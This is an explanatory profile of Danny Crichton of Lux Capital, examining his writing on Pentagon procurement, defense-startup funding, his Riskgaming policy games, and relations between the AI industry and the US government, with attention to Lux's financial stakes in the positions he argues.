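# Danny Crichton on AI, national security and defense technology

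## Who Danny Crichton is and where he sets out his views

Danny Crichton is an American writer and editor at Lux Capital, a venture capital firm with offices in New York and California. He writes about how young companies sell to the Pentagon, what the AI industry and the American government need from each other, and how attackers come to use the same tools as everyone else. Lux puts investors' money into young companies in return for shares. It owns shares in weapons makers and AI developers, so Crichton often comments on markets in which his employer has money at stake.

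He came to these subjects through his work in South Korea. After studying mathematical and computational sciences at Stanford, he went there in 2011 on a Fulbright scholarship to research the country's startups, according to the Manhattan Institute's *Danny Crichton* page. Lux Capital's *Danny Crichton* adds that the research concerned industrial policy, the ways a government steers private industry. He later reported from Seoul on chips, data infrastructure and technology relations between the United States and Asia, and wrote more than 1,000 stories and analyses for TechCrunch, a news site about startups. He also worked as an early-stage investor at General Catalyst and Charles River Ventures, and describes his moves between venture capital and TechCrunch as "VC to TC, to VC to TC, to VC".

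He made the last of those moves in November 2021, leaving his job as managing editor at TechCrunch to become Lux's head of editorial. In *Danny Crichton Joins Lux Capital as Head of Editorial*, he complained that most venture investors were too frightened to fund hard science or defense, and praised Lux as the exception. In November 2026 Lux listed him as "Partner, Research" and editor-in-chief of all its media. He is also a fellow at the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank in New York, whose page still gives his older Lux title.

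### From "Lux Recommends" to Riskgaming

Crichton's newsletter has changed its name twice. Sam Arbesman, Lux's scientist-in-residence, had sent out a selection of science news called "Lux Recommends" for several years. In January 2022 Lux Capital turned it into a weekly with essays by Crichton and named it "Securities", quotation marks included. A podcast of the same name followed that spring. Publication of the newsletter stopped for about two months when Elon Musk closed Revue, which distributed it, and resumed in January 2023 on Lux's own website.

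The issue that marked the return, Lux Capital's *Lux Riskgaming Initiative*, announced a new project to create role-playing games about policy. Lux opened the games to the public in April 2024. In the launch essay, Lux Capital's *Riskgaming*, Crichton named the newsletter and the podcast after them. The newsletter moved to Riskgaming.com, which runs on Substack, in the last week of April 2025.

Crichton and his colleagues made 45 podcast episodes in 2025. Spotify's episode list for Lux Capital's *Riskgaming* has only five from 2026, released between January 7 and February 25. Podstatus' *Riskgaming* (2026), a podcast-tracking page, also dates the latest episode to February 25 and counts 185 in all. The five episodes cover American reindustrialization, construction productivity, under-reported risks, betting markets and career regret. None is mainly about AI or weapons, so his podcast remarks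 on AI mostly concern the models of 2022 to 2025.

### What he means by "securities"

Crichton chose the odd name for its two meanings. In the first issue he called security "the bedrock of innovation", arguing that founders need their health to do good work, workers and investors need enough economic safety to take risks, and democracies need defensive technology to hold off militaristic regimes. He also meant the financial sense of the word, shares and bonds, because he thinks progress depends on what investors are willing to fund.

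Crichton's shortest definition, in a July issue, was "national security, economic security, health security" and the way they add up to human wellbeing (Lux Capital, 2022). On the podcast's pilot, Lux Capital's *A Pod is Born, Alife is Funded, and A Decade is Defined*, he also included jobs, the climate and education.

This definition of security rests on a serious idea, since a country that cannot ship goods or staff its hospitals is in trouble whatever the size of its navy, and Crichton was writing during a pandemic and a supply-chain crisis. But it is so wide that nearly any company Lux might fund counts as a contribution to security, and Crichton has used the word that way. On the pilot episode he offered Alife, a startup that applies AI to in-vitro fertilization, as an example of what "Securities" was about. Lux had just co-led a $22 million investment in Alife. The Lux partner responsible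 was on the show to announce it, although Crichton had said earlier in the episode that his first condition for any job after TechCrunch was never to do "content marketing".

### Lux's stake

Lux invests in defense and AI companies. Garfinkle (2026), in *Lux Capital cofounder Josh Wolfe's limited-odds, high-stakes 2027 predictions*, lists several that Wolfe has backed. They include Anduril, which makes drones and other autonomous weapons; Applied Intuition, which writes software for self-driving vehicles, including military ones; Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models; and Physical Intelligence, which builds AI for robots. Anduril would clearly benefit if the Pentagon bought more from startups. Hugging Face would benefit from rules that favor open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.

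Crichton discloses such ties. When he interviewed Anduril's leaders in July 2022, the newsletter identified the company as part of Lux's portfolio, though his fellow interviewer was Wolfe. Crichton says he joined Lux mostly because of its portfolio, so he may well have believed in funding defense startups before anyone paid him to write about them. Even if he is sincere, he still has a financial interest, so when he argues for a policy that would raise the value of the shares Lux holds, the argument needs support from someone with no stake in them.

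### How a Riskgaming scenario works

A Riskgaming scenario is a wargame with the battlefield taken out. Wargames go back to the Prussian army of the 1800s, whose officers practiced maneuvers with a game named *Kriegsspiel*, and the Pentagon still uses them. Crichton wanted the same tool for business and policy. He told Jim O'Shaughnessy, host of the podcast Infinite Loops (2024), that the idea came to him after the pandemic, when people had returned to conferences and found them as dull as before. Lux wanted technologists, scientists, businesspeople and officials in one room. (A venture firm has its own reasons to want that.)

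Every player takes on a character with a public position and private goals. Nobody sees the whole situation. The players talk, trade favors and make threats, and then each decides alone what to do. Crichton's main design rule is that players may do as they like within their character's incentives. Politicians want votes, chief executives want a higher share price, and journalists want attention. Lux Capital's current *Riskgaming* web page offers a long format for six to ten people, which takes three or four hours, and a short one for up to 50 people, which takes about an hour. Anyone can download the materials for free.

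Crichton himself designed the first scenario, Lux Capital's *Hampton at the Cross-Roads*. It is set in 2024, after a fictional hurricane has wrecked the naval facilities around Hampton Roads, Virginia, and badly damaged an aircraft carrier. Players must decide how much to spend on new carriers in a place where the sea is rising. His first description of the game, in January 2023, centered on the Norfolk Naval Shipyard, a government-owned yard that repairs ships. The finished version centers on a privately owned yard, which better reflects who builds America's carriers. The game has six characters and is played in rounds called "scenes".

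| Character | Private goals | Means |
|---|---|---|
| Mayor Wallace | Win reelection; save the shipyard; see Representative Chase lose | $500,000 in campaign money each scene |
| Representative Chase | Win reelection; see the mayor lose; keep the union small | $2.5 million in outside campaign money each scene |
| Brewer, chief executive of the shipyard's owner | Raise the share price | Sets the size of the workforce; has $100 million, which does not refill |
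| McKinley, union president | Sign up more members | $2 million at the start, plus $200 per member each scene |
| Admiral Reid | Get a carrier deal through the Senate; win promotion | Asks Congress for zero to three carriers |
| Carmichael, newsletter writer | Gain subscribers | Three articles each scene; a public forecast of the share price |

The players have to bargain because these goals partly conflict. Brewer and the admiral both want carriers and get on well, and Brewer has hinted at a seat on the company's board once the admiral retires. But according to the admiral's private instructions, the president wants most of the yard's jobs to be union jobs, while Brewer wants the union weak. Brewer's instructions don't mention the president's demand. The admiral therefore needs McKinley, whom Brewer regards as an enemy.

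McKinley also has a reason to want carriers, because union dues grow with the workforce. A yard of 10,000 workers, half of them in the union, brings in $1 million in dues each scene. A deal in which Brewer tolerates the union and gets carriers in return could suit all three of them. But somebody has to discover that the deal is possible, and somebody has to make the first concession. The admiral also has to judge how many carriers to ask for, because each extra one lowers the chance that Congress approves anything.

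Margaux MacColl, a reporter for The Information, played the union president in 2024, and Crichton quoted an account of it in his launch essay. MacColl offered the congressman $2 million, the union's entire opening balance, to support more union jobs, and he seemed to agree. He then met with the chief executive behind closed doors and came out insisting that he had refused to back job cuts, though MacColl had only his word for it.

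In the transcript published by OSV, O'Shaughnessy's company, Crichton says he wants players to notice that a good outcome for everybody exists, but that each character must give something up to reach it. The company has to sacrifice some earnings to rebuild a sturdier yard, and the politicians have to risk their poll numbers on taxes that voters will feel at once. But elections and quarterly results come too soon for them to do this. He compares the problem to modernizing the power grid, where, a utility executive told him, the first company to invest would show lower returns than its rivals and its board would fire the chief executive.

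### What he thinks a game teaches

A policy memo conveys facts and recommends a course of action. Crichton says that players come away from a scenario with "intuition" rather than answers, a feel for the tradeoffs and for why other people act as they do. He told O'Shaughnessy that two hours of play can teach more than a book that takes eight hours to read.

Some players agree with at least the second part. Payload's *The Pentagon and Silicon Valley Game Out The Tech Arms Race* describes a session, held one July with the Aerospace Corporation, in which government officials played the heads of AI companies while founders and investors played the Pentagon, Congress and the White House. A Space Force officer said afterwards that it had made him "very sympathetic" to industry. Sam Ramji, who runs an AI startup, came away with more empathy for people in government. These accounts are useful evidence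 that the games build sympathy, but they don't show that players go on to make better decisions. The claim about the eight-hour book rests on Crichton's own experience of running the games.

He also says that players who are technologists start out cooperative and become competitive, while those from Washington start out fighting and learn to cooperate. In mixed groups, he says, these tendencies clash and trust often fails. He has watched many sessions but gave no counts.

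### What counts as evidence of his views

Crichton's game "Hampton at the Cross-Roads" reflects his view of what drives investors in public companies. In the game, Brewer's share price falls whenever the company spends its reserves, because Wall Street sees the spending as inefficiency. He made a similar point about Intel, telling O'Shaughnessy that the company has the talent to recover but that investors won't give its leaders five years to do it.

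It is unclear from the game which ending Crichton would prefer. The admiral may ask for three carriers or none, and Crichton wrote of the scenario that "There are no easy answers here, nor are there right ones." The choice of characters is also hard to interpret. No one plays a defense startup or China, which might reflect a judgment about who matters in shipbuilding or just the need to keep the game to six people. The designer Ian Curtiss created other scenarios, such as "Powering Up", on Chinese electric cars, so they are even weaker evidence of Crichton's opinions.

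Crichton's signed essays are the best evidence of his views, because he chose the words and had time to reconsider them. His statements in podcast transcripts come next. They are often franker but looser, and Lux warns that it has not checked the pilot episode's transcript for accuracy. His questions to guests are weaker evidence, since a good interviewer will put a case he doesn't believe in order to hear the reply. Games are the weakest evidence. A guest's answer is evidence only of the guest's view, even when Crichton sounds pleased with it. Episode titles can mislead because they may summarize a guest's argument. For example, "Europe needs national champions, now" sums up the case made by his guest Marko Papic, a geopolitical analyst.

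### Terms for the Pentagon's market

A country's defense industrial base consists of the companies that make what its military uses. In the United States, a few large firms such as Lockheed Martin, called prime contractors or primes, hold the biggest weapons contracts and pass parts of the work to smaller suppliers.

A program of record is a purchase with its own continuing line in the Pentagon's budget plan. Suppliers aim for one because they can then expect money year after year, whereas a prototype contract ends. The gap between a working prototype and a lasting contract is called the "valley of death". A startup there has shown that its product works but still has no steady buyer, and many run out of money while paying salaries and rent. A prime contractor can wait because it has income from other contracts.

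"Dual use" has two easily confused meanings. In the commercial sense, a dual-use technology has both civilian and military customers. Players in the July session saw how this makes spending decisions difficult for a government with a limited budget. Ramji said that in one round the government put too little money into AI for biology, which turned out to have few commercial buyers, and too much into cybersecurity, which has plenty.

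In the other sense, a dual-use technology is one that can both help and harm people. An AI model that finds flaws in software can help the software's owner repair them and help a thief break in. Accounting software that the Army also buys is dual use in the commercial sense but poses no threat. A program for designing viruses can be dual use in the sense that worries security officials even if its only customers are civilian medical researchers.

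## How defense companies are funded and how the Pentagon buys

Crichton set out his fullest argument about defense money in 2022, in the Lux Capital podcast episode *How to recapitalize America's bloated defense industrial base*. His guests were James "Hondo" Geurts, who had run what he described as the Navy's $148 billion-a-year enterprise for buying ships, aircraft and weapons, and Steve Carpenter, who had founded Thematic, a company that helps people create stock indexes. Tracing the industry from the end of the Cold War to the war in Ukraine, Crichton argued that mergers had left the Pentagon with five big suppliers and few mid-sized ones, so American factories could not keep up with a real war. He said investors would not fund new companies because they saw no way to sell them at a profit.

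### From mergers to a missile shortage

The United States cut weapons spending in the 1990s, and defense companies merged. Harrison and Jan (2025), in *Modernizing The Defense Department*, count more than 50 prime contractors in that decade and five now. Crichton thinks the cuts did the most harm to the "mid-market" companies whose products keep operations and logistics going overseas. Geurts said that over a later ten-year period, Pentagon spending rose 23%, while the number of small businesses involved fell 43% and the number of large ones fell 7%. He gave no figure for mid-sized companies but said the country had "completely lost the middle".

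Crichton asked whether giant projects such as the F-35 fighter and the aircraft carrier Gerald R. Ford were driving the mergers. Geurts said no and blamed a habit left over from the Second World War, when the military would freeze a design, spend a year or two on tooling and then build it. Lux's written summary of the episode nonetheless presents the big projects as a cause.

Crichton used the Javelin, a shoulder-fired anti-tank missile, to show what the decline meant in wartime. He took his figures from a commentary by Alex Vershinin for the Royal United Services Institute, a British military think tank. Lockheed Martin made about 2,100 Javelins a year and could perhaps reach 4,000. Ukraine, by some estimates, was firing more than 500 a day. At that rate, a year's output would last about four days, or eight if production reached 4,000.

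The figure of 500 missiles a day looks doubtful as an average. Firing at that rate for a year would use up more than 180,000 missiles, or 87 years of production at the old rate, so Ukraine could not have kept it up for long. But the argument holds even if the figure is ten times too high, because at 50 a day a year's output would still last only six weeks.

It is less clear that startups would have fixed this. Lockheed already had a working missile and a willing customer, but it probably lacked a promise of enough orders, for enough years, to justify a bigger factory in peacetime. That problem comes from how the Pentagon buys, and more venture capital would not solve it.

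### Why investors stayed away

Crichton told Geurts that defense startups struggled to get into programs of record and to raise money. He wanted to talk about fundraising.

Venture investors get paid at an "exit", when another company buys the startup or the startup sells shares on the stock market. In another 2022 episode, Lux Capital's *Lazy tech analogies*, Crichton called exits the most important condition for a strong startup ecosystem. He said an extra bidder raises the price even if it loses. He saw only a handful of likely bidders in defense, such as Raytheon and Northrop Grumman.

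Those bidders also had a valuation problem. Crichton compared them to Goldman Sachs, which he thought could hardly afford Plaid, a financial technology startup, because investors might value Plaid at 50 or 100 times its yearly revenue and the bank at a far lower multiple. Suppose a defense startup has yearly revenue of $20 million and is valued at 50 times that, or $1 billion, while a prime is valued at twice its revenue. If the prime paid the full $1 billion and the stock market then valued the startup's revenue like the rest of the prime's, the startup would add only $40 million to the prime's value. The real loss would probably be smaller, because shareholders might well pay more for fast-growing revenue, but the prime's board would still have reason to hesitate.

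Lux makes its money from exits, so Crichton was describing his employer's problem as well as the country's. But the interests of Lux and the country can differ. In *Lazy tech analogies* he used the point about bidders to criticize the screening of Chinese purchases and a proposal to review American investments in China. He said a Chinese offer for an American chip company raises the price even if Intel ends up buying the company. That is true of auctions, but a security official has to worry about the ones the Chinese company wins.

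His argument about the stock market was weaker. He looked up BlackRock's iShares fund for American aerospace and defense, an exchange-traded fund (ETF), which is a basket of shares that people can buy as a single share. Raytheon made up 20.67% of it, Lockheed 16.06%, Boeing 7% and Northrop almost 5%, for a total of nearly 49%. Crichton complained that money put into the fund went to the past instead of the future.

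But when someone buys into such a fund, most of the money goes to other investors who are selling their shares. Little of it reaches Lockheed, and none reaches a private startup. Crichton didn't make the better argument that high share prices help mid-sized listed companies buy startups, which adds bidders. He and Carpenter offered an alternative basket, the new Lux Security + Tech Index, which Geurts and Lux had created on Thematic. It held 60 listed companies, including the cybersecurity firm CrowdStrike and the software company Palantir. So the episode also publicized a product that carried Lux's name and that all three speakers were connected to. Crichton closed by reminding listeners that nothing in the show was an endorsement of any investment.

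### Capabilities, not markets

Early that year, in Lux Capital's *Investing in capabilities, not markets*, Crichton had already argued that most venture capitalists start with the needs of a customer, such as a company's head of security or finance, and fund software to meet them. He advised them to start instead with what a new product lets people do, and to trust that buyers would come. He conceded that "legions of companies" had built useful things that no one wanted, but said they had failed because they built for one small niche. The big returns, he argued, come when many markets adopt the same capability.

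Investors can't easily use this attractive idea to choose companies, because nobody knows beforehand which inventions will find many markets. When one fails, they can always say it was too narrow.

Crichton's favorite example was Planet Labs, which photographs the Earth from satellites. Insurers can use the pictures, and he recalled that evidence of shelling around a Ukrainian nuclear plant had just made the front page of The New York Times. The company is dual use in the commercial sense, and Crichton added that it learns things from each group of customers that improve the product for the other.

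Hadrian, which appeared in the same newsletter as the essay, runs automated factories that make precision parts for space, aviation and defense companies. Lux had invested in Hadrian's $9.5 million seed round alongside Founders Fund, and was now leading the next round and taking a board seat. Another venture firm, Andreessen Horowitz, led a further round, and the two rounds after the seed raised $90 million in total. Hadrian is the kind of mid-sized supplier that Crichton says America lost, but it illustrates the essay less well because its customers were obvious from the start. Crichton's own case for the company was that those industries would need more precise parts at lower cost. CSIS's *Building at Scale* (2026) announced a June panel with Hadrian's founder, Chris Power, and the Pentagon's acquisition chief, Michael Duffey.

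Selling to both civilian and military buyers was supposed to keep a startup alive while the Pentagon decided whether to buy. Crichton thought cyber defense was the best example. Around the time of the recording, attackers had shut down systems in the Los Angeles school district, and a pro-Russian group had taken Japanese government websites offline. He said schools, ministries, companies and armies all need protection against such attacks and can buy the same products, whereas an aircraft carrier has only one buyer.

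Commercial demand can also pull a company away from military work. After the 2025 game with Space Force officials, Crichton told Payload that founders weigh the money they can make from private customers against "whatever the government's willing to allocate", and that he wants players to ask whether the government pays early or shows up late. Many founders have since stopped trying to serve both kinds of customer. Eric Slesinger, who invests in European defense startups, told Crichton in August 2025 that the field had moved from dual-use companies to "defense first and defense only" ones.

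As his remaining remedy, Crichton said the Pentagon should buy software differently from ships, because a supplier can patch software all the time, while a hull design stays fixed for decades. On a submarine, Geurts said, he would take no chances with the reactor or the hull. But the AI program that searches the sonar signal for targets could change every three months, and the Navy had begun to work that way. His distinction is more useful than a simple one between software and hardware because it depends on how much harm a failure would do, so reactor control software would belong with the hull.

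### Where Geurts disagreed

Geurts wanted more companies in the market as much as Crichton did, but he put more of the blame on the Pentagon. It then had the largest research budget in its history, which he called "a fail". Commercial companies were already developing much of the same technology, and venture-backed startups could develop more if they were confident that someone would buy it. He said the department needed to get on with buying.

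Others have since taken up the complaint. Defense One's *Defense Business Brief* (2026) reports that the Ronald Reagan Institute wants the Pentagon to audit its laboratories for work that duplicates what companies sell. The recommendation doesn't establish how much the laboratories duplicate, which is still an open question.

They also differed over programs of record. Crichton had named them as one of the startups' two problems, and he recalled Geurts telling him that there was no valley of death and that Silicon Valley thought too much about programs of record. Geurts replied that the government should say what capability it needs instead of naming a specific program, and noted that the Navy alone wrote 240,000 contracts a year. A startup that focuses on one budget line may overlook thousands of smaller contracts, though those may not add up to a lasting business.

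### From capital to Congress

Crichton talked less about investors and more about politics in the 2025 episodes. In May he interviewed Kelvin Yu, editor of a collection of 27 policy proposals, for Lux Capital's *How to turn around America's tech-industrial decline, now*. Yu said the government had chosen to let the defense industry consolidate. He was referring to the "Last Supper", which he called the "last breakfast", a 1993 dinner where Pentagon leaders told contractors to expect mergers. He called the rules for defense buying a "Sahara Desert" of legalese.

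Crichton, who had contributed two sentences to the collection, agreed that financiers had pushed engineers aside at companies like Boeing, but said he could not work out why so many industries had declined at once. He praised the proposals for changing particular rules, tax credits and loan programs, and said of one of them that "you don't have to blow up the entire system".

Three months later, talking to Slesinger on Lux Capital's *What's next for European defense autonomy*, he made the system sound much harder to fix. He called the Pentagon's budget "a trillion dollars of jobs welfare" spread over 435 congressional districts. He said members of Congress protect those jobs, so weapons programs continue even after the military has asked to cancel them. He compared what the five primes sell to Cadillacs and Ferraris, and said late budgets add to the cost. A prime that doesn't know when it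 will get paid raises its prices, he guessed by 5 to 20%.

He compared them with Turkey's drone makers and with Hanwha, a South Korean company that had sold Poland billions of dollars' worth of arms at much lower prices. In Lux Capital's *Campfire Capitalism*, a 2023 newsletter, he had already called South Korea and Turkey the "mid-market" of the global arms trade, with good products at prices the Pentagon would sneer at. The kind of mid-market America had lost had grown up abroad, with little involvement from American venture capital.

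If Crichton is right about Congress, his 2022 remedy was too small, because a startup can raise plenty of money and still lose out when the Pentagon has already committed its budget to an older weapon with workers in politically important districts.

### Money came, contracts lagged

Private money has arrived since 2022, so the years since then have been a fair test of his argument. Harrison and Jan report that venture investment in American aerospace and defense startups passed $35 billion in 2024, nearly 40% more than in 2022. The primes have also grown closer to startups. Breaking Defense (2025) describes Lockheed and RTX (formerly Raytheon) as leading investors in startups through their own venture arms, and Defense One's *The Pentagon's new startup focus is pushing established companies* (2025) found older contractors seeking partnerships with newcomers. *Keeping Score on Procurement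 Reform* cautions that it isn't clear that the primes are putting the startups' technology into what they sell.

Startups' contracts have grown too. They won 1.3% of the Pentagon's contracts with defense firms in the first three quarters of 2025, up from 0.6% a year earlier, according to Jeans, Stone and Brock. Federal agencies committed $4.3 billion to security companies backed by venture capital or private equity in fiscal 2025, up 22% (Defense Daily, 2026). In the same year the Pentagon's unclassified contracts reached a record $521 billion, and Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Spending Surge in Fiscal 2025 Set Contracting Record* (2026) found that the largest companies had become more dominant in the market.

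Inc.'s *The Pentagon Wants Innovation. Small, Nimble Businesses Want to Deliver* cites an analysis that found defense technology companies received 1% of contract dollars in 2025, and 88% of that went to SpaceX, Palantir and Anduril. The other companies shared about one in every 800 contract dollars. Lux invested in Anduril, so it has done well from a change that has barely reached the typical defense startup.

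Brian Katz explains the lag in *From Innovation Ecosystem to Industrial Base* (2026), an essay for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. He divides the valley of death in two. More companies now get from a prototype to production, he says, and sell the Pentagon tens of millions of dollars' worth of equipment a year. Few then reach a program of record worth $100 million or more, with money in the Pentagon's five-year plan. Many people can reject a new product along the way, and the commanders who like it rarely control long-term budgets. The offices that do control them have existing programs to run, and somebody usually has to shrink or cancel one of those to make room for a newcomer.

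Katz fears a generation of "zombie primes", too big for anyone to buy and too small to matter much in a war. He also expects investors to start valuing startups more like traditional contractors if the startups still can't win the big programs. That would close Crichton's valuation gap by lowering the startups' valuations. The primes could then afford to buy them, but the investors who had paid the high prices would take the loss.

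Katz works for Vannevar, a venture-backed defense company, so he has his own reasons to want bigger contracts. But his account fits the figures better than a shortage of capital does. It also supports Crichton's view of programs of record over Geurts's, since a company can win many small contracts and still be unable to plan a factory.

The Pentagon now admits much of this. Pete Hegseth, who runs it, called the department "a bad customer" in remarks quoted by the Foundation for American Innovation's *Remobilizing the American Industrial Machine* (2026). The Ronald Reagan Institute's report card (2026) raised the grade for "Customer Clarity" by two letters. *State of Play in Defense Acquisition* (Schwartz, 2026) lists the government's new methods, including agreements that guarantee purchases, raise quantities and reach subcontractors directly. Such agreements would have helped with the Javelin.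 Cadenazzi, a Pentagon official, says in Defense Daily's *Defense Watch* that the department wants to get cash and stable orders to the primes' smaller suppliers, whose disappearance worried Crichton.

Faster buying has not yet meant more competition. Bloomberg Government's *Thousands of Pentagon Vendors Operate Mostly Without Competition* (2026) identified 7,294 companies that got at least 90% of their money from the Army, Navy or Air Force without competing for it. Spending with them rose 57% in fiscal 2025, to $97 billion. *Keeping Score on Procurement Reform* reports that about 30% of contract dollars still go through cost-plus contracts, a share that has hardly moved. Under these contracts, the government covers a contractor's costs and adds a fee, which gives the contractor little reason to save. Hegseth set out to change these patterns with his January 2026 overhaul, but fiscal 2025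 had already ended, so the figures can't yet show whether he has succeeded.

### Hartung's objection

William Hartung, a longtime researcher of the arms industry, doubts that the Pentagon should want the technology venture capitalists are promoting. In 2024 he co-wrote *A.I. Won't Transform War. It'll Only Make Venture Capitalists Richer* for The New Republic. The article argues that investors promise AI and other new technology will transform war, play on the fear of China, and profit from contracts whether or not the weapons work. Americans heard similar promises about the "electronic battlefield" in Vietnam and Ronald Reagan's missile shield. The article cites a Wall Street Journal investigation that found most small drones from American startups had failed in combat in Ukraine. It also accuses the industry of hiring former officials to lobby for looser oversight.

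Abou-Elias and Hartung (2026), in *The Pentagon Is Going "AI First"*, make the same charge against Hegseth's overhaul, which they say will remove checks on shoddy work and price gouging. The rise in spending without competition gives their claim some support.

Neither article is aimed at Crichton or mentions Lux. But the investors named in the 2024 article, Founders Fund and Andreessen Horowitz, are Lux's co-investors in Hadrian and make money the same way Lux does.

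The best reply to the 2024 article starts from its own concession that carriers and F-35s are expensive, slow to replace and increasingly vulnerable, and that cheaper weapons in larger numbers would make sense. The existing contractors also oversell. Harrison and Jan, whose firm owns shares in Anduril, note that Lockheed delivered 110 F-35s in 2024, all of them late, by an average of 238 days, while the program still paid contractors hundreds of millions of dollars in performance fees. When a startup develops a weapon with its investors' money and the weapon fails a test, the investors bear most of the loss.

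That protection works only if the Pentagon tests before it buys in bulk, and Hartung expects it to skimp on testing. His objection is strongest against AI weapons that no one has tried in battle, and much weaker against Hadrian's machined parts or a bigger Javelin factory, where a buyer can measure the product and count the output.

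## The AI industry and the American government

Better buying rules help only if technology companies want the Pentagon as a customer, and many of their engineers did not. Crichton explored the reasons in an August 2023 Lux Capital episode, *Lt. Gen. Jack Shanahan on rebuilding trust*. He and Wolfe interviewed Shanahan, a retired lieutenant general and the first director of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, which the Pentagon set up to bring AI into its operations.

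### From Vietnam to Project Maven

Crichton traced the split between Silicon Valley and the Pentagon to the Vietnam War. In *Labor Refuge*, the Lux Capital newsletter that introduced the episode, he wrote that Silicon Valley had been a center of the defense industry. Then antiwar protesters burned down computing centers at several universities, and entrepreneurs from the counterculture set the direction of the internet. He thought the military's need for better AI was bringing the two sides closer again, but that a "wide chasm of distrust" remained between the Pentagon and many software engineers.

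Crichton's example was Project Maven, a program to have AI pick out objects in drone video. The Pentagon started the program and Shanahan ran it. Google was a contractor until its employees forced it to withdraw. Crichton mistakenly said that Google had launched the program.

Crichton and Wolfe presented the task as rebuilding trust. Modern War Institute's *Teaching Technology, Innovation, and Modern War at Stanford, Part 4*, an account of a talk Shanahan gave to students, offers more practical lessons. One concerned openness about the work. Another was why companies used to have "federal systems divisions", which worked only for the government while everyone else served commercial customers. With such a division, a company can take military contracts without assigning them to engineers who object.

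Shyam Sankar, an executive at Palantir, dates the split differently. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026), he blames the "Last Supper" of 1993 and the mergers that followed, and calls the result "the Great Schism". If he is right, the Pentagon can win technology companies back by buying from more of them. But Google already had the Project Maven contract when its employees revolted, which fits Crichton's history better.

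Employees now have less power over the matter. In spring 2026, Google agreed to supply AI for classified work even though some of its staff opposed it, The Information reported in *Google Signs Classified AI Deal With Pentagon Amid Employee Opposition*.

### Three policies he wanted changed

Crichton thinks the technology industry depends on Washington as well. In *DC to Silicon Valley*, a January 2024 editorial for the Manhattan Institute's magazine, City Journal, he credited government policy with creating America's startup economy. In 1954 Congress let companies deduct research costs, and in 1981 it added a research tax credit. In 1979 the Labor Department let pension funds invest in venture capital. Looser antitrust rules also made it easier to sell a startup. He accused Washington of undoing these policies just after a year in which the industry had lost 400,000 jobs and Silicon Valley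 Bank had collapsed.

His first complaint was about Section 174 of the tax code. Companies used to deduct software engineers' salaries in the year they paid them. To make the 2017 tax cuts look affordable, Congress scheduled a change that would spread the deduction over five years, or 15 for research abroad. Under the old rule, a startup that took in $1 million and spent all of it on American engineers owed no federal income tax. Under the new one, it could deduct only $100,000 in the first year, so it owed 21% of the other $900,000, or $189,000, despite making no profit. Crichton dated the change to 2023, but it applied from the 2022 tax year.

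He correctly doubted that Congress would pass the bipartisan fix proposed at the time. The bill lost momentum within weeks, as Carta's *Push for markup slows tax bill's momentum* reported, and later died in the Senate. A July 2025 tax law restored the immediate deduction for domestic research but kept the 15-year rule for foreign research. His complaint about the 2017 change was the strongest of his three, because the change taxed companies on profits they didn't have and members of both parties wanted to fix it.

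Crichton's second complaint was that antitrust enforcement by Lina Khan's Federal Trade Commission (FTC) blocked startups' exits. Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine, made the same case a year later, quoting a J.P. Morgan researcher who thought enforcement had "effectively sidelined the largest technology companies" as buyers.

Crichton's main example doesn't support his case against the FTC. He blamed it for stopping Adobe's $20 billion purchase of Figma, a design software company. The companies abandoned the deal because they saw no way to get approval from European and British regulators, and the Justice Department, not the FTC, handled the American review. Figma stayed independent and went public in July 2025 at a valuation of about $19 billion, which gave its investors an exit about a year and a half after the deal ended. Khan left the FTC in 2025, and her successor, Andrew Ferguson,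 initially kept her merger guidelines.

Third, Crichton criticized Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rules that limited the special terms a private fund could offer some of its investors. He argued that large pension funds need such terms, for instance the right to withdraw money early, and that the smaller investors have good lawyers too. A federal appeals court threw out the rules in June 2024.

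Lux had a stake in all three disputes, since it invests in startups that hire engineers, depends on exits, and raises the kind of private funds the SEC wanted to regulate. Crichton wrote openly as a venture capitalist. He discussed taxes, antitrust and the SEC again on the podcast in May 2025 with Bobby Franklin, the head of the venture industry's trade association.

The antitrust complaint also fits badly with a December 2023 episode of Lux Capital's *Securities*, a month before the editorial, in which he and Wolfe warned of AI monopolies and argued for competitive, open systems. The editorial listed the FTC's interest in OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft among the agency's offenses. He could reply that open models would restrain the largest AI companies better than regulators could. But the exit he wanted to protect, selling promising startups to those companies, makes the companies larger.

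### National models and Sakana AI

Crichton announced the editorial in Lux Capital's *DC, Japan, and Space*, where he also explained why Lux had led a $30 million seed round for Sakana AI. The Tokyo research laboratory builds AI models with methods inspired by nature, such as evolution. Crichton saw it as part of a "new global axis of national AI hubs", where companies draw on local researchers and government support. He wrote that American firms had dominated digital technology for two decades, and that other governments didn't want that to happen again with AI.

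He also argued that talent gathers in Silicon Valley because talent is already there, but that people who attend the same conferences tend to settle on the same approach. Distance, language and academic culture can shield researchers elsewhere from that consensus, and one of them might find a method that changes the field. He still expected America to "almost certainly dominate" the next generation of AI, and he advised investors to bet mostly on American companies and keep some money for foreign ones.

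This is a good reason for an investor to own shares in a Tokyo laboratory, but a weaker one for a government to pay for a national model, since a country can benefit from discoveries made abroad. Governments pay for national models because they don't want to rely on a supplier that another government controls.

The best evidence for Crichton's argument about research came less than a year later. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, a model that performed well although its final training run had cost little. Its success suggested that researchers outside Silicon Valley could find a cheaper way to develop capable models, but it benefited America's main rival.

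### Scale or openness

In January 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion on data centers. Crichton and his colleague Laurence Pevsner discussed the plan on April 1, 2025, with Jared Dunnmon, who had worked on AI at the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit. Lux Capital released the conversation, *For America, is big or open best for AI models?*, at the end of May.

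Dunnmon was as worried about chips as about models. He had noticed instructions in DeepSeek's documentation for running the model on Huawei's Ascend chips. He reasoned that a free and fairly good model would win users worldwide. If later versions ran best on Chinese chips, those users would start buying the chips, and investment would move from Nvidia and its suppliers to Huawei. The Chinese products wouldn't have to be the best, he said, because for most tasks people stop caring about quality once a model is good enough.

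He also explained why a free model isn't necessarily transparent. Fully open-source AI includes the training data and code as well as the model, or in his words "the recipe, not just the dish". An open-weight model such as DeepSeek's comes without the data and code. Its users can test it but can't read through it for hidden behavior, and V3 alone takes up more than a terabyte. Crichton added that openness gives limited protection even for ordinary software, recalling a popular JavaScript package in which a deliberately planted flaw had gone unnoticed for three weeks.

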